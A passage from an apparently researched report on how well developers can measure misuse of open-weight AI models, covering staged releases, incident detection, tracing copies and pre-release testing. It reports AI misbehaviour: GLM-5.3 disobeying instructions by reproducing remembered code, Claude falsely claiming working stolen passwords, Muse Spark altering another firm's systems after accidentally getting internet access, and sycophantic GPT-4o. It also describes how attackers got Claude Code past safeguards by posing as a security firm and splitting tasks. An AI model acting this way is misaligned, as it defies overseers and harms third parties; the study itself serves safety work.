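Ordinary uses are common too. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million scientific articles to see which language models researchers used. In 2026, 44.0% of the papers that used only one family of models used an open-weight one. Researchers at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of using one. The sample covers only published research, and scientists have unusual needs, but it documents a large group of legitimate users who would not appear in OpenAI's or Anthropic's logs.

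Together with the programming and games on OpenRouter, this suggests that most use of open-weight models may well be ordinary. No study has measured what proportion of use is ordinary across all downloaded copies.

### Whether reweighting can use these figures

Each source counts something different and leaves out a different group.

| Source | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports | Messages or conversations by topic | Everyone who uses another company's model or runs their own |
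| OpenRouter | Tokens by topic, for open and closed models | Local use, big cloud platforms, most consumer apps |
| Internet scans | Exposed machines and their models | Private machines, and all requests |
| Hugging Face | Published models and downloads | Whether anyone uses a copy, and for what |
| Dunivin | Papers that used a language model | Everything outside published research |

Some of these figures are good enough to try forecasting accidents and ordinary errors. Suppose a model sometimes loses track of who is speaking, but only during role-play, and its provider knows how often this happens. If role-play rises from 19% to 52% of use, the overall rate of this fault should rise by a factor of about 2.7. The provider would have to convert tokens into requests and assume that role-play on open models resembles role-play on closed ones. The forecast would be rough, but still better than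 assuming no change.

Misuse is harder to forecast because the published categories group requests by topic rather than purpose. "Programming" covers both a student's homework and an attacker's malware. In the invented chatbot example, hostile requests were only 1% of use after release but caused 95% of the harm, so a usage study could describe the other 99% perfectly and still be of almost no help in predicting total harm.

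Hosts could in principle measure the share of hostile conversations on their own services. If one conversation in a thousand is hostile, a sample of a million would contain about 1,000 hostile conversations, enough for a good estimate if they could be identified accurately. But a classifier that wrongly flags just 0.5% of harmless conversations would add about 5,000 false alarms, making the hostile share look six times as large as it is. Staff could correct for this by checking random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged conversations.

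OpenRouter is well placed to extend such a measurement to independent hosts. If it applied the same test for harmful purpose to open and closed models, the ratio of their hostile shares would estimate how much that share changes when independent hosts take over hosting. Nobody can make this measurement for models on private machines. A developer can only try a range of assumptions about them, and 201 exposed hosts with "uncensored" prompts are too weak a basis for choosing the top of that range.

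## Models released in stages, from restricted access to open weights

Developers cannot learn from usage studies how many people will try to misuse a model they have not yet published. Some have tried to learn this through a *staged release*, in which they widen access in steps and review the evidence between steps. Past staged releases are rough natural experiments, because anyone can compare what the developer recorded and predicted during a restricted stage with what was discovered later.

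### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text for several paragraphs. OpenAI had trained four versions, with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters. At first it published only the smallest, because it feared that people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It published the others in order of size, in May, August and November.

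Each stage was therefore an open release of a weaker model. Anyone could download and retrain that version, and OpenAI had no logs of what they did with it. Its staff looked for misuse by monitoring online forums and consulting outside experts. OpenAI also gave several universities early access to the larger versions. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of generated news stories out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the largest. A team at the Middlebury Institute retrained GPT-2 on extremist writing and found that it could produce propaganda for several ideologies.

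The small increase from 6.72 to 6.91 suggested that the largest version would add little to what people could already do. In November, OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". It had found people discussing GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that they had used it that way. It published the largest version and warned that it could not be aware of every threat.

Little serious misuse of GPT-2 has come to light since, so the forecast seems to have been right, though forum monitoring would miss a lot of misuse. In late October 2019, Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a retrained GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments for a US government consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, more than half of all those submitted. Weiss was studying how vulnerable such consultations are and told the officials what he had done. Someone with worse intentions would not have told them, and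 OpenAI would probably never have found out.

GPT-2's staged release could not show whether staging prevented any harm. The model may have been too unreliable to be worth abusing, in which case publishing everything in February would have led to the same result. Other people could also build the model themselves, as two researchers from Brown University did in August 2019 when they published their own copy of the largest version, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. And finding no misuse of GPT-2 provides little reassurance about a model that writes much better.

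### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI instead launched DALL-E 2, which generates images from written descriptions, as a hosted service with a waiting list in April 2022. It had removed the most explicit sexual and violent images from the training data, and it also filtered requests. By mid-May, users had created more than 3 million images. OpenAI reported that it had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly. Its reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations, which is fewer than about one in every 6,700 images downloaded or shared.

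OpenAI then admitted more people, and by the end of September anyone could sign up. The early record was a reasonable basis for that decision because OpenAI still ran the model, filtered requests and could close accounts.

In August 2022, the British company Stability AI published the weights of a rival image generator, Stable Diffusion. The accompanying software included a filter for sexual images, but users could disable it with a small change to the code. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse imagery from the internet, found 20,254 AI-generated images posted to a dark-web forum in one month. Its analysts examined 11,108 and judged 2,978 to be illegal. The foundation warned that offenders could download everything they needed and work offline, where nobody could detect them.

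Two years later, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt at the Oxford Internet Institute counted nearly 35,000 downloadable variants of image models, each retrained to depict a particular person. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and 96% of the variants depicted women. Making a variant could take as few as 20 photographs of the person.

None of these figures measures the effect of opening a model. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion are different models trained on different data, and OpenAI never published DALL-E 2's weights. The counts also have different denominators, or none. The comparison does reveal a gap in the record of a restricted service. DALL-E 2 users could not retrain the model on 20 photographs of an acquaintance, so even a perfect log would have contained no example of this. In the reweighting formula, retraining belongs to u, the share of new use for which the old record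 provides no harm rate.

### GLM-5.3 before its weights were public

Z.ai first restricted GLM-5.3 and later published it, possibly after changing it. The company launched the model on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai writes that this ability developed faster than expected as the company extended the later phase of training. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, but it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Tests of GLM-5.2 two months earlier were therefore a poor guide to GLM-5.3.

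Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release. Concordia later wrote a risk framework with Z.ai staff, in which Tse and colleagues describe the staged release. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. A wider group then gained access, including through an API, and Z.ai published the weights once its safety evaluations and preparations were complete.

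The restricted period was short. Z.ai had promised to release the weights about two weeks after launch, or around 28 August. The Italian technology company noze dates the release to 25 August in its *GLM-5.3*. Ordinary customers also had access for at least part of this time. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article written before the weights came out, lists subscriptions from $18 a month and prices for the API. Z.ai could therefore have collected evidence from hosted use as well as reports from its partners.

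Z.ai disclosed far more about the model's skill than about the safety review. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), which uses the company's Chinese name, reports that trials with Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security firms such as Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab uncovered 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects. Z.ai announced that total at launch, so the trials took place before the two-week delay. The total also measures how well the model finds flaws, not whether it would refuse to help an attacker. The model card describes the benchmarks in detail, including which websites the model could reach during each test, but gives no results from the safety review.

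Z.ai said it had systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks while still helping people fix bugs, teach or carry out authorised security tests. It said only verified users would get the most sensitive cybersecurity functions, through a "trusted access" programme. Of these protections, only the training would remain in the published weights. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would be unable to control how people changed or used the model after publication.

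The licence adds one more control, but a narrow one. It is close to the MIT licence, a standard licence that lets people do almost anything with the software. However, a company must pass a security review before selling access to the model if its group has revenue above $10 billion over twelve months. Z.ai decides the scope of the review. This affects only the largest cloud companies, which probably have better security than most hosts. Smaller hosts and private users need no review, and criminals would ignore the requirement.

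### What outside evaluators found after release

CAISI, the US government's evaluator, published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights came out. According to Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, CAISI found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues published their own assessment on 29 September, concluding that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyber attacks without human help, an ability they had first seen in Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that April. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on 30 October, which found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

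Z.ai's claims about capability held up well. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3's published weights on 13 simulated attacks that required many dependent steps. The model completed three of them at least once, which was Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

Both Anthropic and Irregular found, however, that the safeguards did little to prevent misuse. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and offers Mythos only to vetted organisations, so it benefits if people conclude that such restrictions are necessary. Irregular's separate test makes the finding more credible.

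Irregular also planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, code remembered from training had helped the model. Irregular then forbade the model to reproduce remembered code in separate tests, but the model repeatedly did so anyway. High scores on known flaws may therefore exaggerate how well GLM-5.3 would do on unfamiliar software. Any previously unreported flaws that Z.ai's partners found are better evidence of that skill, because the model could not have remembered the answers.

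The disobedience matters to any company that lets the model act on the company's systems. Security partners could have discovered it before release, since it occurs in the unaltered model without an attacker. Z.ai's model card doesn't mention any such finding.

Three days after the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that this alarm may be exaggerated. It cites American and British government tests in which another open model, Kimi K3, never achieved the most serious kind of break-in on 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20. But Z.ai reports ExploitBench scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 54.4% for GLM-5.3, so the Kimi K3 tests are weak evidence about GLM-5.3.

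### The case that open access helps defenders

Z.ai argued that advanced tools for cyber defence should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not controlled by a few companies with closed models. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," it wrote on X. It offered to audit selected open-source projects, give their developers access for defensive work and add code checking to its programming software.

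An incident at Hugging Face strongly supports this argument. After an OpenAI agent broke into the company's systems in the summer of 2026, safeguards prevented leading American models from helping with the investigation, so Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2. Safeguards harm victims when they cannot distinguish them from attackers, and a company with its own copy of an open model does not need a provider to make an exception. Even Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can benefit defenders.

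The number of flaws found is less useful for deciding whether to publish weights. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 with Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use, and Z.ai announced its total of 2,436 before publishing GLM-5.3. These results show that skilled defenders benefit from access to a capable model, but not how much more the public gains when everybody, including attackers, has access.

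The timing of release affects this balance. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they disclose it publicly. If Z.ai's partners reported some flaws shortly before the launch, the makers would have had only a few weeks to fix them before attackers could search the same software with the same model. Britain's AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders and put it at four to seven months for GLM-5.2. Another two weeks would add about a tenth to that. Small teams without access to a restricted model can't use much of this time, which is a point in favour of Z.ai's offer to scan their code.

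### What two weeks of restricted use can reveal

A short restricted stage is a good way to find common errors. Suppose partners give the model 10,000 tasks and never see a certain error. By the rule of three, the error's rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, at least on similar tasks. That would rule out an error that ruins one answer in a hundred, but an error at that limit could still occur 300 times a day in a service that handles a million tasks daily.

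Two weeks is also long enough for experts to discover that a model is much more capable than its developer expected. A single working attack on well-protected software proves that the model can produce one, so experts don't need to wait for rare events.

Misuse is much harder to observe. Vetted security firms have little reason to commit crimes with a model, particularly while the developer is watching, so Z.ai's partners would probably report no misuse whether or not GLM-5.3 was safe to publish. Paying customers are more varied, but those with criminal plans had a reason to wait, since Z.ai had announced that they would soon be able to run the model privately.

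Some harms also take longer than two weeks to come to anyone's attention. Suppose that harms occur evenly through a stage of t days and take m days on average to reach the developer, with delays that follow an exponential distribution (most fairly short, a few very long). The share of them that the developer knows about when the stage ends is

1 − (m/t)(1 − e^(−t/m))

If developers hear about an incident 60 days after it happens, on average, they will have heard of only 11% of the incidents in a two-week stage by the time it ends, compared with 69% for a six-month stage. The 60-day average is hypothetical, but a break-in can easily go unnoticed for that long. By contrast, OpenAI spotted the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days because the fault was visible in ordinary conversations and a very large number of people were using the model that way.

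Outside evaluators also need time. CAISI and Anthropic published their findings three to five weeks after the weights came out. If evaluators had received the model on 14 August and worked at the same pace, Z.ai would have had both sets of findings by about 18 September. It could then have strengthened the model's training or decided not to publish the weights. The actual findings came too late to change the release, and people had downloaded GLM-5.3 more than 94,000 times by 2 September, according to noze. Z.ai was very unlikely to give its unreleased weights to an American competitor or government agency, but it could have asked evaluators it trusted to do similar work.

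### What a stage needs in order to inform the next one

GPT-2's early stages let realistic users do whatever they liked with the weights, but the models were weaker than the final one. GLM-5.3's restricted stage used the model intended for open release, but most of its users were unlike those who would use the open weights, and as far as is known they could not alter the model. A developer can combine several kinds of stage so that each covers gaps in the others.

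| What people can do in the stage | What the developer can estimate | What it still cannot know |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted partners use the hosted model | Capability and common faults | How other people will use it |
| Applicants chosen at random use the hosted model | The ordinary mix of requests, and some attempts at misuse | What people do when nobody is watching |
| Partners retrain the model and remove its filters | How well the built-in safeguards last, and what the model can do without them | How many people will make such changes |
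| Anyone downloads a smaller version | How quickly altered copies spread | What the larger version adds |

Permission to retrain the model matters most before a developer publishes the weights, because retraining is the main thing open weights allow that a hosted service usually doesn't. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers simulate such tampering and give auditors full access to the weights. They also list four groups whose abilities developers should consider: ordinary users with ready-made jailbreaks, skilled developers with a single powerful machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources like the developer's own. A stage that includes only prompt-based attacks represents only the least capable of these groups.

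Ideally, partners would do this work on machines that the developer controls, because a leak makes the weights public before anybody has reviewed the results of the restricted stage. Stability AI gave researchers the weights of Stable Diffusion before its public release, and somebody leaked them online. In 2023, the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA leaked about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers.

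A hosted stage can also provide evidence about how the model behaves without its filters. When a filter blocks a request, the provider can still let the model write an answer, withhold it from the user and have reviewers grade it. The provider can then measure harm rates with and without the filter on real requests rather than invented ones. This would have been useful for GLM-5.3, since Z.ai was about to publish the model without the screening around its hosted service. The method works as described only for text. If the model is using tools, the provider would have to run the blocked task in an isolated copy of the system to prevent damage.

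The developer also has to publish, or at least write down, what it expects and which results would stop the release. Z.ai announced an approximate date for the weights on launch day, before it had finished its review. It could still have postponed the release, but customers and competitors were expecting the model, and no published threshold required a delay. A stated forecast would also help after the release. If a developer predicts that retraining will remove the model's refusals in a day but add little to its skill, outside evaluators can check both claims, and the developer can learn how far to trust its own review next time.

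Each stage must last long enough for its results to affect the next. Z.ai published a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, before it released the larger model's weights. Flash could have served the same purpose as GPT-2's smaller versions, particularly since people had downloaded it more than 440,000 times by 2 September, almost five times as often as the larger model. But the larger model's weights came out only days after Flash, which left hardly any time to see what people did with Flash first.

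## Incident records and what goes unseen after release

Even if Z.ai had waited several months after publishing Flash, it would have learned only about the harms that somebody noticed and reported. The number of harms in any record is the true number multiplied by the detection rate:

recorded harms = true harms × detection rate

Suppose a hosted model causes 100 harms in a year and its provider detects and records 80% of them, for a count of 80. The provider then publishes the weights. Harms rise to 1,000 a year, but only 5% are recorded, so the count falls to 50. Someone comparing the two counts would think harm had fallen by more than a third, when it had grown tenfold. If the new detection rate is known only to lie between 5% and 80%, a count of 50 could mean anywhere from about 63 to 1,000 harms.

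A low detection rate also makes a clean record weaker evidence of safety. By the rule of three, if a million requests produce no recorded harm, the rate of harm is probably below 3 per million, provided that someone would have noticed every harm. If people would have noticed only 5% of harms, the upper bound is 60 per million.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters between a harm and a public database. The harm must be detectable, and someone must recognise it as a failure of AI, make a record that survives, and pass it to a person who reports it. The database's maintainers must then learn of the report, and the case must fit the database's definition of an incident. If 60% of cases pass each filter, about 5% pass all six. Publishing a model's weights mainly affects the early filters, because much of the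 detection and recording relies on the provider's logs.

Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to raw counts because a bias that stays the same from year to year largely cancels out. If 5% of harms are recorded in both years, a doubled count means that harm doubled. But publishing a model's weights changes the share of harms that gets recorded, so the bias does not cancel out when comparing the last hosted year with the first year after release.

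### How a provider finds misuse

Providers usually monitor their services in layers. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes fast classifiers that screen requests and answers as they occur, slower classifiers that examine whatever the fast ones flag, and periodic reviews of the combined logs for patterns that both missed. Automated monitoring still misses many incidents. In a study of generative AI cloud services that the paper cites, people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That study covered service incidents in general, and deliberate misuse may be harder to spot because the user is trying to hide it.

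The best-documented misuse investigation concerns an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The attackers told Claude they worked for a legitimate security firm and divided the operation into small technical tasks that each looked harmless alone. Anthropic eventually detected the operation because the activity was sustained, then spent ten days mapping it, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations.

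The logs showed that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved major steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote, and from this the investigators concluded that it was analysing stolen information. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, which is useful evidence about the limits of such attacks that the victims could not have supplied.

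If the group had run a downloaded model on its own servers, the model's developer would have had no accounts to link, no prompts to read and no list of targets to warn. The victims might still have found traces on their networks. But the attackers relied mostly on standard open-source tools for testing security, so an investigator could have recorded an ordinary break-in without suspecting AI was involved.

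Investigations of attacks at the organisations affected are nevertheless the main source of evidence left after a release. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines findings from Google's hosted model, Gemini, with those of Mandiant, Google's incident response business, which works with victims. Mandiant's findings don't depend on the model developer's logs, though they may not reveal which model the attackers used.

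Providers can also match their logs to public content. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) described a group of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian-origin network. The accounts produced batches of short comments that then appeared on X and Telegram under profiles that seemed to be from different parts of the world. Someone who saw only the posts would have found it harder to trace them to one source.

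The 80% detection rate in the invented example may be too high even for a hosted service. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of dating apps on which Claude, posing as real people, sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The operator's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed the fraud. In another case, an activist hacker ran a campaign for a month on stolen access keys, which mixed the attacks with legitimate customers' traffic. Anthropic found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic only after outside researchers tipped it off. It also cannot observe such operations directly once their content leaves Claude, so it relies on public reporting and other companies' data to learn what happened next.

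An apparent rise in misuse can result from better detection. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, and they say improved detection may have contributed. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the total of 832 cannot be used to calculate how common misuse is.

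### Tracing a model after release

A developer of open-weight models can use indirect evidence instead of logs. Tse and colleagues recommend watching for misuse of comparable hosted models, monitoring altered copies that people publish, and sharing warnings across the industry. They acknowledge that these methods still reveal less than logs would.

Records of misuse on hosted models are a reasonable guide to attackers' methods. Anthropic expects the techniques in the espionage case to be common across leading models, although it can see only how people use Claude. They are a poor guide to how much misuse occurs overall, because people who fear detection have a reason to choose a model they can run privately. The security company ReliaQuest reports that users of criminal forums increasingly prefer "uncensored" open-weight models for their privacy and predictability. Flashpoint, another security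 company, says that attackers now produce malicious code mostly on their own systems. Both companies sell protection against such threats, and neither gives a count of attacks.

Forum discussions can also differ from what attackers do. In the attacks that Check Point Research (2026) examined, people used prepared instruction files to turn coding agents into hacking tools, while forum users still mostly typed unstructured prompts. A developer that monitored only the forums would have underestimated the more capable attackers.

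Altered copies on public sites are easier to study. A developer can search for versions of its model, test whether they still refuse harmful requests and see how soon the first unrestricted version appears. But according to Casper and colleagues, sites such as Hugging Face hold so many models that the sites can struggle to identify those that break their rules. And a group that alters a model for its own use has no need to upload it.

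*Watermarks* are meant to help investigators trace an output to its source. One common method for text uses a secret key to choose certain words, which the model slightly favours as it writes. A detector with the key then checks whether those words appear more often than expected by chance. When the watermark depends on the software that generates the text, anyone running the model can switch it off. Developers can instead build the watermark into the weights, but Casper and colleagues report that ordinary changes such as compression, further training or merging two models can make current watermarks of this kind undetectable.

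A *fingerprint* identifies a copy of the model rather than its output. The developer might train the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question, or add a faint pattern to the weights. This could help prove that a suspicious online service runs a particular model. But an investigator must be able to query the service or inspect its weights, so a fingerprint is of little use when the only evidence is a phishing email. Someone can also train a new model on the old one's answers, a process called distillation, and the new model may not carry the fingerprint.

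Ancestry tests need no signal planted in advance, because a retrained copy's weights still resemble its parent's, while separately trained models have largely unrelated weights. Researchers have used these similarities to reconstruct family trees of models and to test statistically whether two models have independent origins. Comparing two models takes little computation, but Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping a site the size of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. Existing tests are also less reliable for models merged from several parents, distilled models and models whose origin someone has deliberately disguised.

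Even a perfect ancestry test would identify only the model's parent, not the person who used the model. To learn about harm, developers need reports from victims, hosts, and companies that adapt models. They may not know whom to tell, and businesses may prefer to keep their failures private.

Legal duties fill only part of this gap. Under the EU AI Act, as Mengesha and colleagues explain, developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must report serious incidents, but companies that deploy those models must do so only if their own system counts as "high-risk". With open weights, the duty to report therefore often falls on a developer who doesn't know about the incident. Authorities don't have to publish the reports they receive. California's law covers only a handful of leading developers and the most severe events. As of May 2026, the only other AI-specific reporting requirement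 was a New York law due to take effect in 2027.

### What public incident databases count

Two public databases, the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AIAAIC Repository, collect cases largely from general and trade media, and editors review public submissions, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). A few people can therefore have a large effect on which incidents are included. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that seven submitters had supplied more than 70% of the AIID's incidents.

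The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to sort news articles. When Mengesha and colleagues compared it with the AI Incident Database (AIID), the monitor listed 9,218 incidents and the AIID listed 1,460. Much of this difference comes from method. The monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so a later article about the same event can be counted as a new incident. Both databases are more likely to include sudden, dramatic harms reported in English than slow or widely spread ones.

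A count can also change greatly because one company publishes a figure. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found 2 matching entries for 2024, representing two harms, and 12 for 2025, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Most of the 2025 total probably comes from three composite entries, one of which is based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. OpenAI could make that statement because it runs ChatGPT. Nobody could produce the same figure for a model running on thousands of private machines, so the database would show far more harm from the hosted model even if both caused the same amount.

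Entries often lack the information needed to tell hosted models from downloaded ones. The AIID has fields for the system's developer and deployer, but these do not record whether a chatbot runs on open weights, who hosts it or whether anyone has retrained it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 incidents, links each case to the provider and deployer of the AI system, but not to the supplier of any general-purpose model inside it. This suits the study's purpose of comparing incidents with companies' disclosures to investors. But a case involving a shop's chatbot could be linked to the shop and its software supplier with no mention of the model that wrote the answer.

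An incident record can even name the wrong model. Anthropic reports that Moonshot AI secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, but it could see the requests arrive. A harmful answer to one of these requests could have been recorded as a failure of Kimi. Anthropic also found criminals selling access to a different model as access to Claude.

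The field also has no settled way to count one flaw that affects many operators, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. If a published model gives the same dangerous medical advice at 500 clinics, a database could record one incident or 500.

For these reasons, no public count of open-weight incidents is good enough to compare with a count for hosted models. Even a correct count would need a measure of use, just as robotaxi crash reports need mileage. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, and the range for total harm from downloaded models may well be that wide. The databases can still provide a minimum count, and individual entries can reveal kinds of harm that a developer had not considered.

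### What outsiders can find in open weights

A high detection rate is of little use to outsiders if the provider keeps the results to itself. If a provider detects 800 of 1,000 harms but publishes only 20 case studies, the public learns of 2% of the harms, less than the 5% detected in the earlier example of a released model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can hold detailed incident data that nobody else can analyse. Outsiders then can't use those data to hold developers accountable.

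Providers publish selectively. Anthropic describes the cases in its 2026 report as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse. Choosing cases this way is sensible for warning defenders, but readers cannot calculate a misuse rate from them. A company may also have commercial reasons to emphasise attacks it stopped.

Published cases can also be hard to check. Anthropic's full report on the espionage campaign did not name the victims or list technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other investigators could look for. Anthropic's shorter announcement originally said the attack made thousands of requests per second. A day later, the company corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Outsiders had no logs that would have revealed this large error. Anthropic's 2026 report is easier to check because it includes internet addresses and domains for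 several of its cases.

Open weights let outsiders audit a model without the developer's cooperation. They can attack it with the same tools that criminals would use and study its internal workings, which an ordinary API doesn't expose. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the leading ones. Another team can also reproduce a published failure years later because a downloaded copy doesn't change, whereas a hosted model may change within a week.

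FAR.AI tested Llama without its refusals, and Irregular discovered GLM-5.3's disobedience, both using published weights. If both models had been available only through their developers, the public might never have learned of either result.

Outside scrutiny also has limits. Tse and colleagues caution that its benefits depend on people having the skills and coordination to act on what they find, and a little-known model may attract few testers. Casper and colleagues report that some developers of open-weight models use legal terms or technical obstacles that discourage good-faith safety testing. More fundamentally, reproducing a failure in a laboratory shows that it can happen, but not how often it harms people.

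Hosting and open weights therefore tend to expose different failures.

| Failure | Easier to find with | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bias or weak refusals in the model itself | Open weights | Anyone can test and alter the same version |
| False safety claims by the developer | Open weights | Outsiders can repeat the developer's tests |
| Misuse spread over many harmless-looking requests | Central operation | The provider can link requests and accounts |
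| A sudden fault in everyday use | Central operation | One company receives feedback from many users |
| Harm that occurs after the output leaves the model | Neither | Victims, other companies and police have most of the evidence |

A hospital that runs its own model, however, can compare the model's answers with what later happened to its patients, which a chatbot provider usually can't do. Outsiders can also find many faults in a hosted model by using it.

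### Estimating the detection rate

A provider can measure its detection rate for some kinds of attack by staging misuse. Testers open ordinary accounts, carry out simulated attacks and see how many the monitoring staff find without being warned. If staff find 40 of 50, the detection rate for that kind of attack is about 80%. Independent hosts of an open-weight model could run the same exercise on their own services. The measured rate would be too high if real attackers were better at hiding than the testers.

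Another option is to estimate the total number of attacks by comparing two separate records. Suppose a provider finds 60 attacks in its logs, investigators working for victims find 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The provider has found 60% of the investigators' cases. If the lists are independent, it has also found about 60% of all attacks, so the total is about 100. Google has both kinds of evidence for Gemini and could attempt such an estimate if the victims' investigators can tell when attackers used Gemini.

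The lists are probably not fully independent, because a conspicuous attack is more likely to appear on both. That makes the detection rate look too high and the total too low. Comparing the AIID with the OECD's monitor would have this problem, since Mengesha and colleagues think the two draw on substantially overlapping sources. When models run on private machines, the developer has no list of its own to compare with the victims' list.

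## What developers test before release, and what rules let them carry over

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses most of its ways to count harm, so it has to learn as much as it can before release. Two audits suggest that few developers run the necessary tests, or at least that few report them.

*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, RAND, 2026) reviews 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. It argues that most current evaluation methods were built for hosted models and miss risks specific to open weights, and it proposes "proportional" methods that cover those risks. One family met all four of the paper's criteria, and most met none. A developer whose models met none may still have tested them thoroughly in the ways that suit a hosted service.

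Casper and colleagues looked at fewer models in more detail. In October 2025 they chose the most downloaded model from each of ten organisations, those with the most downloads on Hugging Face among organisations that had released general-purpose models that year. They added six image and video generators that other researchers had linked to deepfakes. They searched the models' technical reports and model cards for five kinds of safety measure.

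| Measure | Language models that report it (of 10) | Image and video models that report it (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Removing unsafe training data | 6 | 2 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Tampering evaluations | 1 | 0 |
| Staged release | 0 | 0 |
| Ways to trace copies | 0 | 0 |

The only tampering evaluation is OpenAI's test of gpt-oss. As Casper and colleagues point out, a developer may have taken a measure without mentioning it. DeepSeek-R1 has no positive entries, yet DeepSeek published a comparison of R1 with and without risk controls, which is some of the best evidence on transfer that any developer has released. Some positive entries also rest on little detail. Developers mention data curation for six language models, but for two of those they give it no more than three sentences. The two audits share an author, Stephen Casper, so they are not fully independent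 judgements of what developers ought to test.

Neither count measures the quality of the reported tests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three main ways to test for misuse: automated tests, attacks by experts, and *uplift trials*, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. It criticises evaluators for often leaving unclear what kind of attacker a test represents. This matters for transfer because a trial in which novices use a filtered chatbot reveals little about what a professional team could do with the weights.

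Developers have few outside rules to follow. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing, but Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that developers make such decisions using their own judgement, with no shared standards. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) says the US government's voluntary review of new models apparently leaves out open-weight ones, although little about the programme is public.

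MacCarthy's main example is Meta's planned move from hosting a model to publishing its weights. Meta offered Muse Spark 1.1 through an API from July 2026 and planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. During a cybersecurity test of version 1.1, a mistake by the testing company gave the model internet access, and the model altered another firm's internal systems. MacCarthy argues that the plan to publish the weights is, if anything, a reason to test version 1.2 more rigorously, since Meta could not recall them once they were published.

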